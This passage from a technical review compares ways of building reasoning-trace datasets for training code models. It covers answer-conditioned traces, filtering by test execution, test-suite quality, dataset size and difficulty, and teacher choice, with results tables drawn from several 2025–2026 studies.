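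MBPP has only three tests per problem, so some of the kept programs may be wrong. That is unlikely to explain the gap, since a model given a correct reference program should make fewer mistakes than one without it. A verbatim fragment of the reference program appeared in 92.1% of the answer-conditioned traces, compared with 12.2% of the instruction-conditioned ones. Cutting the instruction-conditioned traces to the length of the answer-conditioned ones again made no difference (70.7% on MBPP+, compared with 70.8% uncut, over two training runs).

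The size of the effect is much less certain on code than on mathematics. The training sets are small, and the MBPP+ gap was 11.9, 5.3 and 11.3 points in the three runs. The HumanEval+ gap is 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Both benchmarks are easy. The mathematics gap grew with difficulty, so coding contest problems might show a larger gap, but Lee and colleagues did not test them.

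### Why a correct trace can teach a bad habit

When a student meets a new problem, it writes each token of its trace from $p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$, which depends only on the problem and what it has written so far. A teacher that sees only the problem writes in the same way. If the developer then keeps only the traces that reach the correct answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the ones that survive:

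$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The filter makes some traces more common than others, but the teacher still wrote each of them without knowing $y$.

When the teacher has the answer $y$ in its prompt, its traces come from a different distribution, $q(r \mid x, y)$. Lee and colleagues contrast $p(r \mid x)$ with $p(r \mid x, y)$, but $q(r \mid x, y)$ need not equal $p(r \mid x, y)$, because nothing makes the prompted teacher follow Bayes' rule. The teacher can write a sentence that neither the problem nor the earlier reasoning supports. SFT then raises the probability of that sentence given only $x$ and $r_{<t}$, and a student without the answer can only learn to guess.

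For "Backspace", a teacher that has read the program might open its trace by stating that the strings should be compared from the end, without first trying anything else. A student trained on many such openings learns to state a method immediately. On an unfamiliar problem, that method will often be wrong, and the rest of the trace will be an attempt to justify it.

This account fits a detail in Lee and colleagues' results. Instruction-conditioned traces for the same 438 problems also stated the answer early 48.9% of the time, yet the student trained on them scored 94.0%. An early answer seems harmless when the teacher has found it quickly and goes on to check it. Zelikman and colleagues noted in 2022 that rationalisation samples from a different distribution. They thought this distribution might be a better one to search for rationales, but left open when rationalisation would help.

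### How far the result carries

Lee and colleagues' main experiment doesn't test the reason for showing a model the answer, which is to get traces for problems it can't solve alone. Qwen3-8B had solved all 935 problems without help, and the student was a copy of the teacher that already scored 95.2%, so its score had more room to fall than to rise. In a second experiment, closer to STaR, they added answer-conditioned traces only for the problems that the model had failed. The score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, even though the student now saw more problems. With a weaker starting model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, adding these traces lowered the score by only 1.5 points, and the result was still about 11 points above the untrained model.

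The harm also occurs when an unrelated model writes the traces. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when trained on traces from a model in NVIDIA's Nemotron family and 10.2 points on traces from one in the GLM family, though both teachers were about the same size as the student. Among the eight models that Lee and colleagues trained, each on its own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was largest for models that stated the answer much earlier when they could see it (the correlation was 0.96), so a developer can estimate the risk from a small sample of traces before training.

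The prompt matters too, and it varies between pipelines. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), a model receives an accepted contest program with output from running it, and writes a step-by-step solution to a story version of the problem. The prompt forbids any reference to the code, but it also requires every step to advance towards the final answer, which is close to the instruction that caused the harm in Lee and colleagues' tests. TraceForge is another pipeline whose teacher writes traces for a given answer. Su and colleagues' student seems unharmed. About 40% of its 10,802 training examples were the software tasks with answer-conditioned traces, and its AIME scores held steady or rose slightly. But Su and colleagues did not train a second student on instruction-conditioned traces, so gains from the other examples could have masked a smaller loss.

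Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, show that answer-conditioned traces can help when no instruction-conditioned ones are available. They collected 417 competition mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in 32 attempts each. Rationalising from the numerical answer, as in STaR, left the student worse than the untrained model. They then showed the model a full human solution and asked it to fill in the gaps as if it were solving the problem alone. Ordinary SFT on the resulting traces raised scores on the training problems but generalised poorly, so they changed the loss to

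$$\sum_t \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{full}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{partial}}\big) \Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The first term pulls the student towards the original model's predictions when it can see the whole solution. The second, with weight $\gamma$, pushes the student away from the predictions that the original model makes when it sees only a list of key results, since those favour jumping from one result to the next. The student then beat the untrained model on all three mathematics benchmarks, mostly when it had many attempts at each problem.

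Mendes and colleagues needed a further step for reasoning models, because Qwen3's traces kept mentioning the human solution even when the prompt told the model not to, and contained fewer self-corrections. The researchers had the model write each token without seeing the solution, and replaced the token only if a copy that could see the solution gave it too low a probability.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) comes closest to the case that matters for code, in which a strong teacher trains a different, smaller student on contest problems. Hugging Face had R1 write solutions to Codeforces problems from the statement alone and from the statement with the organisers' editorial. Qwen2.5-Coder students trained on the statement-only traces did better on LiveCodeBench by a "modest, yet consistent" margin, although Hugging Face had expected the editorials to improve the traces. Editorials exist for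 only about 60% of the problems, so the two training sets may not have covered the same ones. The gap was small compared with Lee and colleagues' 16 points, perhaps because an editorial gives the teacher an explanation rather than a finished program to justify. Still, showing editorials to a teacher that could already solve the problems did not improve its traces for training.

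## Filtering examples by running the code

SFT teaches a student to copy faulty programs as readily as sound ones, so some teams run every program the teacher writes and discard the examples whose programs fail. Ahmad and colleagues tried this with OpenCodeReasoning, but left the filter out of the finished dataset because it lowered their student's scores. Other teams have since found little or no gain from it. Part of the reason is that tests miss some faulty programs and remove a lot besides faulty programs.

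### What tests catch and what they miss

A contest solution passes only if it gives the right output on every test within the time limit. Some problems have several right answers ("print any valid route"). These need a special judge, a function that checks whether an answer is acceptable instead of comparing it with a stored one. In *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 47,136 contest problems, 25.4% of the problems needed special judges.

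Contest organisers keep most of their tests private. He, Choi and colleagues found that these tests are unavailable for 80% of problems, so people who build datasets generate their own, often with small inputs. On small inputs, even slow programs can finish within the time limit. For example, a program for "Backspace" that tries every combination of key presses checks only 1,024 combinations for a ten-letter string, so it passes any test of that size, but it would never finish on 100,000 letters. They found that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests are correct but too slow.

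Large test inputs don't always catch slow programs. Suppose a program takes about $n \times d$ steps on a tree with $n$ nodes and depth $d$. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program might need a few million steps. If the tree is one long chain, $d$ equals $n$ and the program needs 10 billion steps, so only a test that contains such a chain will show that the program is slow.

He, Choi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write three kinds of input: small ones modelled on the samples in the problem statement, random ones produced by generator programs, and ones produced by programs each designed to make one plausible but flawed solution fail. A validator program discarded inputs that broke the problem's rules. Up to eight accepted human solutions per problem supplied the expected outputs.

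They then compared the verdicts with those of the official tests by measuring precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that pass.

| Programs tested (AtCoder problems) | Tests | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | TACO | 21.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | HARDTESTS | 60.0 | 94.7 |
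| GPT-4o, average over difficulty levels | TACO | 88.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o, average over difficulty levels | HARDTESTS | 94.9 | 98.3 |

Nearly four in five of the small model's programs that passed TACO's tests on the hardest problems were wrong. TACO's tests also rejected more than a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs. The full TACO tests are somewhat better than these figures suggest, because He, Choi and colleagues removed the official tests that TACO includes for some problems before evaluating the rest.

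*CodeContests+* (2025) replaced the tests for the CodeContests problems and checked the new ones against 1.72 million solutions with known verdicts. Twice as many problems then had tests that met the same thresholds for accepting correct solutions and rejecting incorrect ones.

### Testing a circuit against a reference

Engineers describe digital circuits in hardware languages such as Verilog. Many circuits store a state that changes with the ticks of a clock, and a reset signal returns them to a known starting point. A test that sets these two signals wrongly cannot show whether the circuit works.

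Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, built a tool that tests a new circuit against a reference design. It finds the clock and reset signals in the reference, feeds both circuits the same random inputs in simulation and compares their outputs. A typical circuit with memory goes through 100 sequences of 1,000 clock changes with the reset behaving as designed, then another 100 with random resets. It fails if any of these 200,000 comparisons shows a mismatch.

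The tool wrongly rejected 0.3% of correct circuits. To measure what it misses, Zhu and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V3 plant subtle errors in circuits with memory. The tool caught 65% of these errors, compared with 40% for tests that DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Each simulated sequence lasts 500 clock cycles, which is too short for some errors to appear. For example, a fault that shows only when a 16-bit counter overflows takes 65,536 cycles to reach.

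Zhu and colleagues used the tool to build a training set in three steps:

1. They collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from GitHub, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote a description of each.
2. R1 received only the description and wrote a trace and a new circuit. This gave about 150,000 triples of instruction, thought and code.
3. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted the descriptions, with five tries at each. Zhu and colleagues kept a triple only if none of these attempts matched the original circuit.

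They also dropped triples whose original Verilog could not be turned into a physical circuit, and those whose R1 code closely resembled benchmark problems. That left 87,000 triples.

The functional check in step 3 selects for difficulty. It tests the small models' circuits but not R1's, so a trace that leads R1 to a wrong circuit can stay in the training set. The check may also favour bad descriptions. If DeepSeek-V3 leaves out that a circuit resets when the signal is low, both small models will probably fail to match the original, and the triple stays in the set. Zhu and colleagues compared R1's circuits with the originals only when they chose problems for later reinforcement learning. After they also removed the problems that the student already solved in all five attempts, 3,100 remained.

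Even so, training on the 87,000 triples raised a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 31.3% to 65.2% on the VerilogEval v2 benchmark's task of writing circuits from descriptions. R1 scored 77.5%. The student's improvement doesn't show whether also checking R1's circuits would have raised its score further.

### Students trained on correct and incorrect programs

To test the filter, Ahmad and colleagues ran the programs in the 445,618 OpenCodeReasoning examples whose problems came from CodeContests, using at most 50 tests for each. They then trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all of these examples, on the 151,251 that passed every test, and on an equal number that failed every test.

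He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, ran a smaller version of the experiment. They labelled 13,583 examples by whether the program passed all of TACO's tests, and drew 6,000 correct and 6,000 incorrect ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, and repeated the experiment on a copy that had already trained on 30,000 examples. He, Choi and colleagues had R1 write one C++ solution for each of about 46,600 problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on all the solutions and then on the 13,000 that passed the HARDTESTS tests.

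The three teams used different sets of LiveCodeBench problems, so the scores are comparable only within a study:

| Study | Training examples | LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, 14B | all 445,618 | 54.1 |
| | 151,251 correct | 47.0 |
| | 151,251 incorrect | 52.3 |
| He, Shafique and colleagues, 7B | none | 12.6 |
| | 6,000 correct | 18.5 |
| | 6,000 incorrect | 18.2 |
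| The same, after 30,000 examples | none further | 26.4 |
| | 6,000 correct | 34.7 |
| | 6,000 incorrect | 35.0 |
| He, Choi and colleagues, 7B | none | 17.0 |
| | all 46,600 | 32.9 |
| | 13,000 correct | 25.2 |

Students trained on incorrect programs did at least as well as those trained on correct ones in every matched pair but one, where they trailed by 0.3 points. Ahmad and colleagues found by far the largest gap in favour of incorrect programs, 5.3 points, but their two students scored almost the same on their other benchmark, CodeContests (15.5% and 15.3%).

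The comparisons with the full sets are less informative because the full sets were about three times as large. He, Choi and colleagues' experiment had only one solution per problem, so the filter also reduced the number of problems. Only 32,500 problems in HARDTESTS have tests, so some problems were probably removed because they had none.

Noisy labels may have hidden a small benefit from correctness in the experiment by He, Shafique and colleagues. If 60 of every 100 programs in their pool were right and TACO's tests had the same error rates as on GPT-4o's programs, about 43 of the right programs would pass and 17 would fail, while about 5 of the wrong ones would pass and 35 would fail. A third of the "incorrect" set would then be correct programs, and the comparison would understate any benefit from correctness.

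*OpenThoughts* compared a wider range of filters. For each subject, its developers generated 63,200 answers and used each filter to cut them to 31,600. No filter beat training on all the answers, which were twice as many. In mathematics, training on 31,600 randomly chosen answers gave an average score of 64.8%, compared with 61.4% for answers chosen by asking a GPT model to verify them.

The best filter for code was a simple text classifier trained to distinguish R1's answers to Codeforces problems from GPT-4o-mini's. It favours text that resembles R1's, without running the code. The OpenThoughts team decided not to filter answers.

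### How the filter changes the mix of problems

Keeping only correct solutions thins out the hard problems, and the effect can be large. Take 100 easy and 100 hard problems, with one solution for each, and suppose that the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | Share that is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Correct solutions | 90 | 30 | 25% |
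| Incorrect solutions | 10 | 70 | 87.5% |

In general, if a share $h$ of the problems is hard and the teacher solves hard problems at rate $s_h$ and easy ones at rate $s_e$, the hard share after filtering is

$$\frac{h\, s_h}{h\, s_h + (1-h)\, s_e}$$

This equals $h$ only when the two rates are the same. A set of correct solutions and a set of incorrect ones therefore differ in difficulty as well as correctness, so comparing the scores of students trained on them mixes the two effects.

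Ahmad and colleagues checked the difficulty of their examples and found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. They explain their result this way. The explanation also fits He, Choi and colleagues' experiment, where the filtered student lost 6.6 points on easy LiveCodeBench problems but 15.4 on medium ones.

Weak tests remove fewer hard examples, but only because they let wrong solutions through. If the tests in the example above also pass half of the wrong solutions, hard problems make up 41% of the examples that remain instead of 25%, but more than half of the solutions to those hard problems are wrong.

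Difficulty doesn't explain every result. He, Shafique and colleagues also compared training on 4,000 easy examples with training on 4,000 hard ones. The untrained student scored 17.9% with the easy examples and 13.7% with the hard ones, and the other student scored 35.2% and 29.6%. If their correct examples were also easier, that difference in difficulty should have given the correct examples an advantage. The scores were equal, so either correctness had no effect at this scale or noise in the labels hid its effect.

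A developer can reduce the skew by sampling more solutions and keeping the same number for each problem. If the teacher has a 30% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, it has a 99.7% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. But a 30% success rate across hard problems can also mean that the teacher always solves three in ten and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts won't help.

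### Correct and incorrect traces for the same problems

The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to use the same problems in every training set. He, Choi and colleagues did this in a second experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) on its own traces. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, and they kept the 4,989 problems with at least one passing and one failing solution. Each training set had one solution per problem, either always correct, always incorrect, or chosen at random.

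| Training set | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B as released) | 38.5 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Incorrect solutions | 34.0 | 48.4 | 54.9 |
| Randomly chosen solutions | 32.8 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| Correct solutions | 36.0 | 55.2 | 60.0 |

With difficulty held fixed, training on correct solutions beat training on incorrect ones by 2 points on pass@1 and about 5 points on pass@10. This is weak evidence for the filter. The test had only 105 problems, so 2 points is about two problems. The random set mixes correct and incorrect solutions, so its pass@1 should have fallen between the other two, but it was the lowest. Chance differences between training runs are probably as large as the pass@1 gap. Training on any of the three sets also lowered the model's pass@1.

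The experiment covers only problems that Qwen3-4B sometimes solves, and the same model served as both teacher and student. It can't show how incorrect traces from a much stronger teacher would affect a student.

### A dataset built on verified solutions

The best case for verification comes from *rStar-Coder* (2025), a Microsoft-led dataset of 418,000 contest-style problems and 580,000 solutions. The dataset started from 37,754 problems written by people, and GPT-4o wrote new ones that draw on the same algorithms. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, then wrote 16 solutions to each problem.

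On LiveCodeBench, rStar-Coder's 7-billion-parameter student scored 57.3%, compared with 51.3% for OpenCodeReasoning's student of the same size. Its 14-billion-parameter student scored 62.5%, 3.1 points ahead of OpenCodeReasoning's. These gains are difficult to attribute to verification because the rStar-Coder students also started from a different base model, Qwen2.5-Coder, learned from a different teacher, saw about 14 times as many problems and went through the data six times instead of three.

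In a narrower and more useful comparison, the developers built two datasets from 150,000 of the made-up problems. In one, GPT-4o wrote the test inputs directly, and these rarely contained more than about a hundred items. In the other, GPT-4o wrote programs that could generate inputs of up to 100,000 items. The student trained on the second dataset scored 44.6%, compared with 42.9% for the first, and the gain on hard problems was 2 points. Better tests therefore brought a small gain, though they may have changed which problems were kept as well as which solutions.

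The filter in rStar-Coder is also less strict than the word "verified" suggests. For problems written by people, rStar-Coder kept only the solutions that passed all tests, unless QwQ-32B had failed the problem every time, in which case all of its solutions were kept. This rule keeps the hardest problems in the dataset, but it also admits solutions that are known to be wrong.

### When no tests exist

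The made-up problems in rStar-Coder had neither tests nor reference solutions, so rStar-Coder ran the 16 solutions on at least 50 inputs. If enough solutions gave identical outputs on every input, it accepted both the outputs and the solutions that produced them. Independent mistakes seldom produce the same wrong output repeatedly. On 64 problems with known answers, this method labelled 96.8% of the outputs correctly. When GPT-4o wrote the inputs and outputs itself, only 12.7% were right.

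Requiring solutions to agree brings back the bias against hard problems, more strongly. The developers normally required 60% of the solutions to agree, or 10 of 16. If QwQ-32B has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it produces at least 10 correct solutions less than 1% of the time. For problems derived from harder Codeforces problems, the developers lowered the threshold to 40%, or 7 solutions, which a problem with the same 30% chance would meet about one time in six. A lower threshold also makes it easier for solutions that share a misreading of the problem to be accepted as correct.

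Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, did without running the programs at all. Qwen3 models wrote eight solutions to each of 9,168 coding questions, and the same models then checked them in three stages:

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model reads only the solution, guesses the question it answers, and compares the guess with the real question.
2. **Factuality.** The model looks for errors of fact or logic.
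3. **Correctness.** The model decides whether the solution is right.

Each stage ran five times, and a solution needed approval in all 15 checks. If the model's mistakes were independent, a good solution that it approves 95% of the time would pass all 15 checks only 46% of the time, and a bad solution that it approves 60% of the time would almost never pass. But real mistakes are not independent. A model that doesn't know a method is too slow will approve the slow program every time.

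The students nevertheless improved on recent LiveCodeBench problems:

| Model | Aug 2024 – Jan 2025: before → after (%) | Jan – Apr 2025: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0 → 11.3 | 10.1 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1 → 49.0 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.6 → 42.8 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

The headline gain of 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B on code is the sum of its gains on the two test sets, so the average gain is 4.2 points. When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions, its scores on both sets fell below those of the untrained model. This conflicts with the results of Simple Self-Distillation, another 2026 method, which improved code generation by training a model on its own unfiltered output.

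### Whose traces the filter is applied to

Filtering helped both models that trained on their own traces, Lee and Liang's and He, Choi and colleagues', while the experiments with a stronger teacher found no clear benefit. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $s$ be a complete response, trace and program together. If a model trains on its own unfiltered responses, the average direction in which SFT first moves its parameters is

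$$\sum_s p_\theta(s \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_s p_\theta(s \mid x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The model is already as likely to write these responses as it should be, so it has nothing to learn from them. Now keep only the responses that pass the tests, and let $P_\theta(x)$ be the model's chance of passing. The average direction becomes

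$$\frac{1}{P_\theta(x)} \sum_{s \text{ passes}} p_\theta(s \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x)$$

which is exactly the direction that raises the chance of passing. Keeping only the failures would raise the chance of failing. For a model that trains on its own traces, then, the filter supplies all of the useful information.

The result is exact only for the first step, and only if the developer samples from the model without altering its probabilities. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8, which alters them, so training on even their unfiltered examples would have changed the model.

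A stronger teacher writes responses that the student would rarely write, so SFT moves the student towards the teacher even without filtering. A failed test is also weak evidence about the quality of the trace. A program can fail because of one wrong index or a slow loop after thousands of tokens of sound reasoning, and the student can still learn from that reasoning.

When the teacher is strong, filtering gives the developer confidence that most of the programs in the training set work, but any gain in the student's score is likely to be small. Filtering can easily lower the score if the developer does not replace the hard problems it removes. A passing program also does not guarantee a useful trace, since answer-conditioned traces can harm the student even when their programs pass every test.

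Tests matter more in reinforcement learning, where their results are the training signal. He, Choi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the same roughly 5,000 problems, one with TACO's tests and one with their own. Pass@1 fell from 38.5% to 37.0% with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% with theirs. Pass@10 was 57.1% with TACO's tests and 64.8% with theirs.

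## How much data, how hard, and from which teacher

The filtering experiments suggest that the number and difficulty of the examples may matter more than whether every program works. A small model can become worse at programming after training on only a thousand traces.

### Why a few traces can make a student worse

He, Shafique and colleagues call this the valley of code reasoning. They assembled 30,000 examples from contest problems, with traces by a later release of R1 and by KAT-V1-40B, a 40-billion-parameter reasoning model. They drew 10,000 of these at random, then 1,000 from that subset, so the three sets differ only in size. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. Before this training, neither model wrote a separate reasoning trace.

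After training on 1,000 examples, both students scored less than half as high on LiveCodeBench as they had before training. After 10,000, they scored about 50% higher than before training. With 30,000, Qwen gained roughly another 50%, reaching 26.4% compared with 12.6% before training, and Llama doubled its 10,000-example score.

The completion rate shows what went wrong. The table gives the share of responses that finished within about 32,000 tokens, and the share that opened with the marker for reasoning:

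| Training examples | Qwen, finished (%) | Qwen, opened with the marker (%) | Llama, finished (%) | Llama, opened with the marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.4 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 35.1 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| 30,000 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 70.7 |

After training on 1,000 examples, Qwen finished fewer than one response in five. The unfinished ones often repeat the same phrases until they hit the length limit, and a response without a program fails every test. Before this training, the student went almost straight to a short program. A thousand traces seem to be enough to stop it from doing that, but too few to teach it to finish a long chain of reasoning.

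Small flaws do more damage in longer traces. Suppose each token has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting a loop that the student can't leave. A 300-token answer would then finish 97% of the time, but a 10,000-token trace would finish only 37% of the time. Halving the risk per token would raise the 37% to 61%.

If unfinished responses never pass, the score is a product:

$$\text{pass@1} = \text{completion rate} \times \text{share of finished responses that pass}$$

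About 46% of Qwen's finished responses passed when it was trained on 30,000 examples, compared with roughly 50% when it was trained on 10,000. Qwen therefore gained from the larger set because it finished more often, and its finished answers were no better on average. The comparison slightly favors the smaller set, since a student that rarely finishes probably finishes mostly on easier problems.

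Llama fits this account less well. Its completion rate fell from 46% to 35% between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, while its score at least tripled. After 1,000 examples, it opened only 8% of its responses with the marker, so many of the responses it completed may have been short answers in the style it used before fine-tuning, but worse. The two students also have the same marker rate to four digits at 10,000 examples, which may be a copying error.

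The training recipe may have deepened the valley. He, Shafique and colleagues used a batch size of 128 and five passes through the data at every dataset size, so the student got about 40 updates from the smallest set and nearly 1,200 from the largest. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the paper on the OpenThoughts datasets, searched for good settings at each dataset size. For sets of 1,000 to 3,160 examples, they chose a quarter of the learning rate He, Shafique and colleagues used, a smaller batch and seven passes, because large batches give the student too few updates when the dataset is small.

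In the same study, 4,000 hard examples were enough to lift Qwen slightly above its untrained score, so for Qwen the valley seems to end before that point. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) gives a wider range, though, placing the valley between 1,000 and 30,000 examples and using 50,000 to avoid it. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) also cites earlier work that found a similar loss, in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a little long-trace data.

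### What hundreds of thousands of examples add

Ahmad and colleagues expanded OpenCodeReasoning in stages, from 25,000 examples to 736,712, and trained a student at each stage. They began with about 13,000 CodeContests problems and several R1 solutions to each. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples raised LiveCodeBench scores substantially. They then found that R1 solved far fewer hard problems than easy ones, so they chose about 4,500 hard CodeContests problems and collected many more solutions to those. Finally, they added the problems from the other collections. This last stage brought the largest gain, and scores were still rising at the full dataset size.

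Ahmad and colleagues credit the growth in "unique, varied, and difficult questions". The stages don't isolate which of those three mattered, because each stage changed the mix of problems as well as the number of examples. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench when trained on the whole dataset than when trained on the CodeContests examples alone. The whole dataset has about 65% more examples and more than twice as many problems.

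Larger students get by with less. Ahmad and colleagues also tested students that other teams had trained on smaller mixed sets of mathematics, code and science, all starting from Qwen2.5 models:

| Training set | Examples | 7B student, LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) | 32B student, LiveCodeBench pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.7 | 30.1 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000, of which 20,000 are code | 25.5 | 54.1 |
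| OpenCodeReasoning | 736,712, all code | 51.3 | 61.7 |

With OpenThoughts-114K, the 32B student came within 8 points of its score with OpenCodeReasoning, while the 7B student reached only half of its own OpenCodeReasoning score. The datasets differ in subject and source as well as size, so the table is a rough guide. It suggests that results from 32B students, which can learn to reason from a thousand or so carefully chosen examples, don't apply to 7B students.

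### Which questions to ask the teacher

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices in building a dataset affect the student. In each one they changed one step of the dataset's construction, generated 31,600 examples (the midpoint between 10,000 and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale) and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. R1 was the teacher unless they were comparing teachers. Their code score is the average over three sets of contest problems, one from LiveCodeBench.

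The source of the questions made the biggest difference. R1 wrote new responses to code questions from 27 sources. The student scored about 17% before training. Training on questions from OpenCodeReasoning raised its score the most, to 27.5%, followed by questions from Code Golf, a site where people compete to write the shortest program, at 25.3%. Questions from CodeContests gave 18.5%, requests for SQL database queries 7.0%, and one set of synthetic questions only 2.2%. More than half of the sources made the student worse at contest problems, even with 31,600 examples, which is enough data to get out of the valley when the questions are suitable.

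It is hard to tell in advance which questions will be good for training. Guha and colleagues found no clear pattern. Simple machine-written questions sometimes worked as well as carefully collected ones. Models trained on questions from CodeContests scored 9 points lower than models trained on questions from OpenCodeReasoning, which includes the CodeContests questions.

They then mixed the best sources in equal parts:

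| Number of sources | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code score (%) | 23.1 | 27.3 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 20.8 |

Training on two question sources scored 6.5 points higher than training on sixteen. Each added source ranked lower than the ones before it, so the table shows how much adding worse questions lowers scores and gives little evidence about the effect of variety among equally good ones. The two-source mix, Code Golf and OpenCodeReasoning, did no better on code than OpenCodeReasoning alone.

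The table also suggests that the scores are noisy. The first column uses a single source, Code Golf, which scored 25.3% in the earlier experiment. The same recipe scored 2.2 points lower when run again on a new sample of questions. Guha and colleagues report standard errors of about half a point to a point, but those seem to reflect repeated testing of one trained student. A 2-point gap between two recipes could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

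Good questions are scarce, so Guha and colleagues tested asking R1 the same question several times. The student scored 26.5% on code with one answer per question, 27.3% with four and 25.9% with sixteen. All three sets had 31,600 examples, so the sixteen-answer set contained only about 2,000 questions. Using a sixteenth of the questions lowered the student's score by only 0.6 points. They chose 16 answers per question for their final dataset because it produces many more examples from a good source of questions.

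This seems to contradict Ahmad and colleagues, whose largest gain came from new problems, but the reason may be the very different scales. OpenCodeReasoning already had about 34 responses for each of its CodeContests problems before the last expansion, and another response to one of them probably teaches less than a response to a new problem. At 31,600 examples, a student may still benefit from more responses to as few as 2,000 questions.

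### Easy problems or hard ones

Students in the valley study gained more from 4,000 easy or medium examples than from 4,000 hard ones. The easier set raised the untrained student's score by 41%, and the harder set raised it by 7%. Ahmad and colleagues, however, recommend finding more difficult problems, and Guha and colleagues chose a filter that keeps the questions GPT-4o-mini rates hardest.

The OpenThoughts result conflicts less than it seems to. Guha and colleagues picked the winning filter by its average over mathematics, science and code, and the hard coding questions won on the first two subjects:

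| Coding questions kept | Code (%) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated hardest by GPT-4o-mini | 27.7 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Chosen at random | 28.6 | 50.2 | 40.5 |

The filter did no better than random choice on code. Hard coding questions may teach a general habit of longer reasoning that helps with mathematics and science, but this experiment gives no evidence that they make a 7B student better at programming.

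Ahmad and colleagues did get higher code scores with hard problems, but they also used more data. Student size alone can't explain the disagreement, since they trained 7B students too. The starting model doesn't explain it either, at least within the range that He, Shafique and colleagues tested, because both of their starting models did better when trained on the easier set.

Data scale is a better explanation, because it determines which problems a student is close to solving. Ahmad and colleagues break down the LiveCodeBench scores of the three 7B students by difficulty:

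| Training set of the 7B student | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 49.3 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 80.6 | 16.9 | 1.6 | 25.5 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 95.4 | 64.0 | 18.0 | 51.3 |

A student that scores 15% to 25% overall solves almost no hard problems, so nearly all the improvement it can make is on easy and medium ones. The students in the valley study scored between 13% and 35%. A student that already solves 95% of the easy problems has to improve mostly on harder ones. This explanation fits all three studies, but none of them tested it by training a strong student on equal numbers of easy and hard problems.

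He, Shafique and colleagues found that students trained on the easy and hard sets had the same completion rates and used the opening marker equally often, so the advantage of easy problems does not come from learning to finish. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) measures difficulty relative to the student and combines it with data quality and the student's ability into a compatibility score. That score correlated strongly with how much students gained from different datasets. On this view, a fixed label such as "hard" is of limited use, because the same problem can be out of reach for one student and routine for another.

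### Whether the best model is the best teacher

Guha and colleagues also had three reasoning models answer the same coding questions and trained a student on each set of responses. The table adds each teacher's own average on the same three code benchmarks:

| Teacher | Teacher's own code score (%) | Student's code score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 59.9 | 29.5 |
| R1 | 58.8 | 27.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2.2 | 0.5 |

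They conclude that a weaker model can be the better teacher, counting QwQ-32B as weaker because R1 scores slightly higher on average over all subjects. On code, though, the two models' averages over three benchmarks are nearly equal, with QwQ-32B ahead by 13 points on LiveCodeBench and behind by 9 on another. The gap of 2.3 points between the students is also about the size of the difference between the two Code Golf runs. An appendix gives the R1 student a score of 19.2%, with a standard error of 3.4, which would make the QwQ-32B student's lead much larger but also much less certain. The result is good evidence that a 32B teacher can match one twenty times its size, but weak evidence that a model worse at programming teaches it better.

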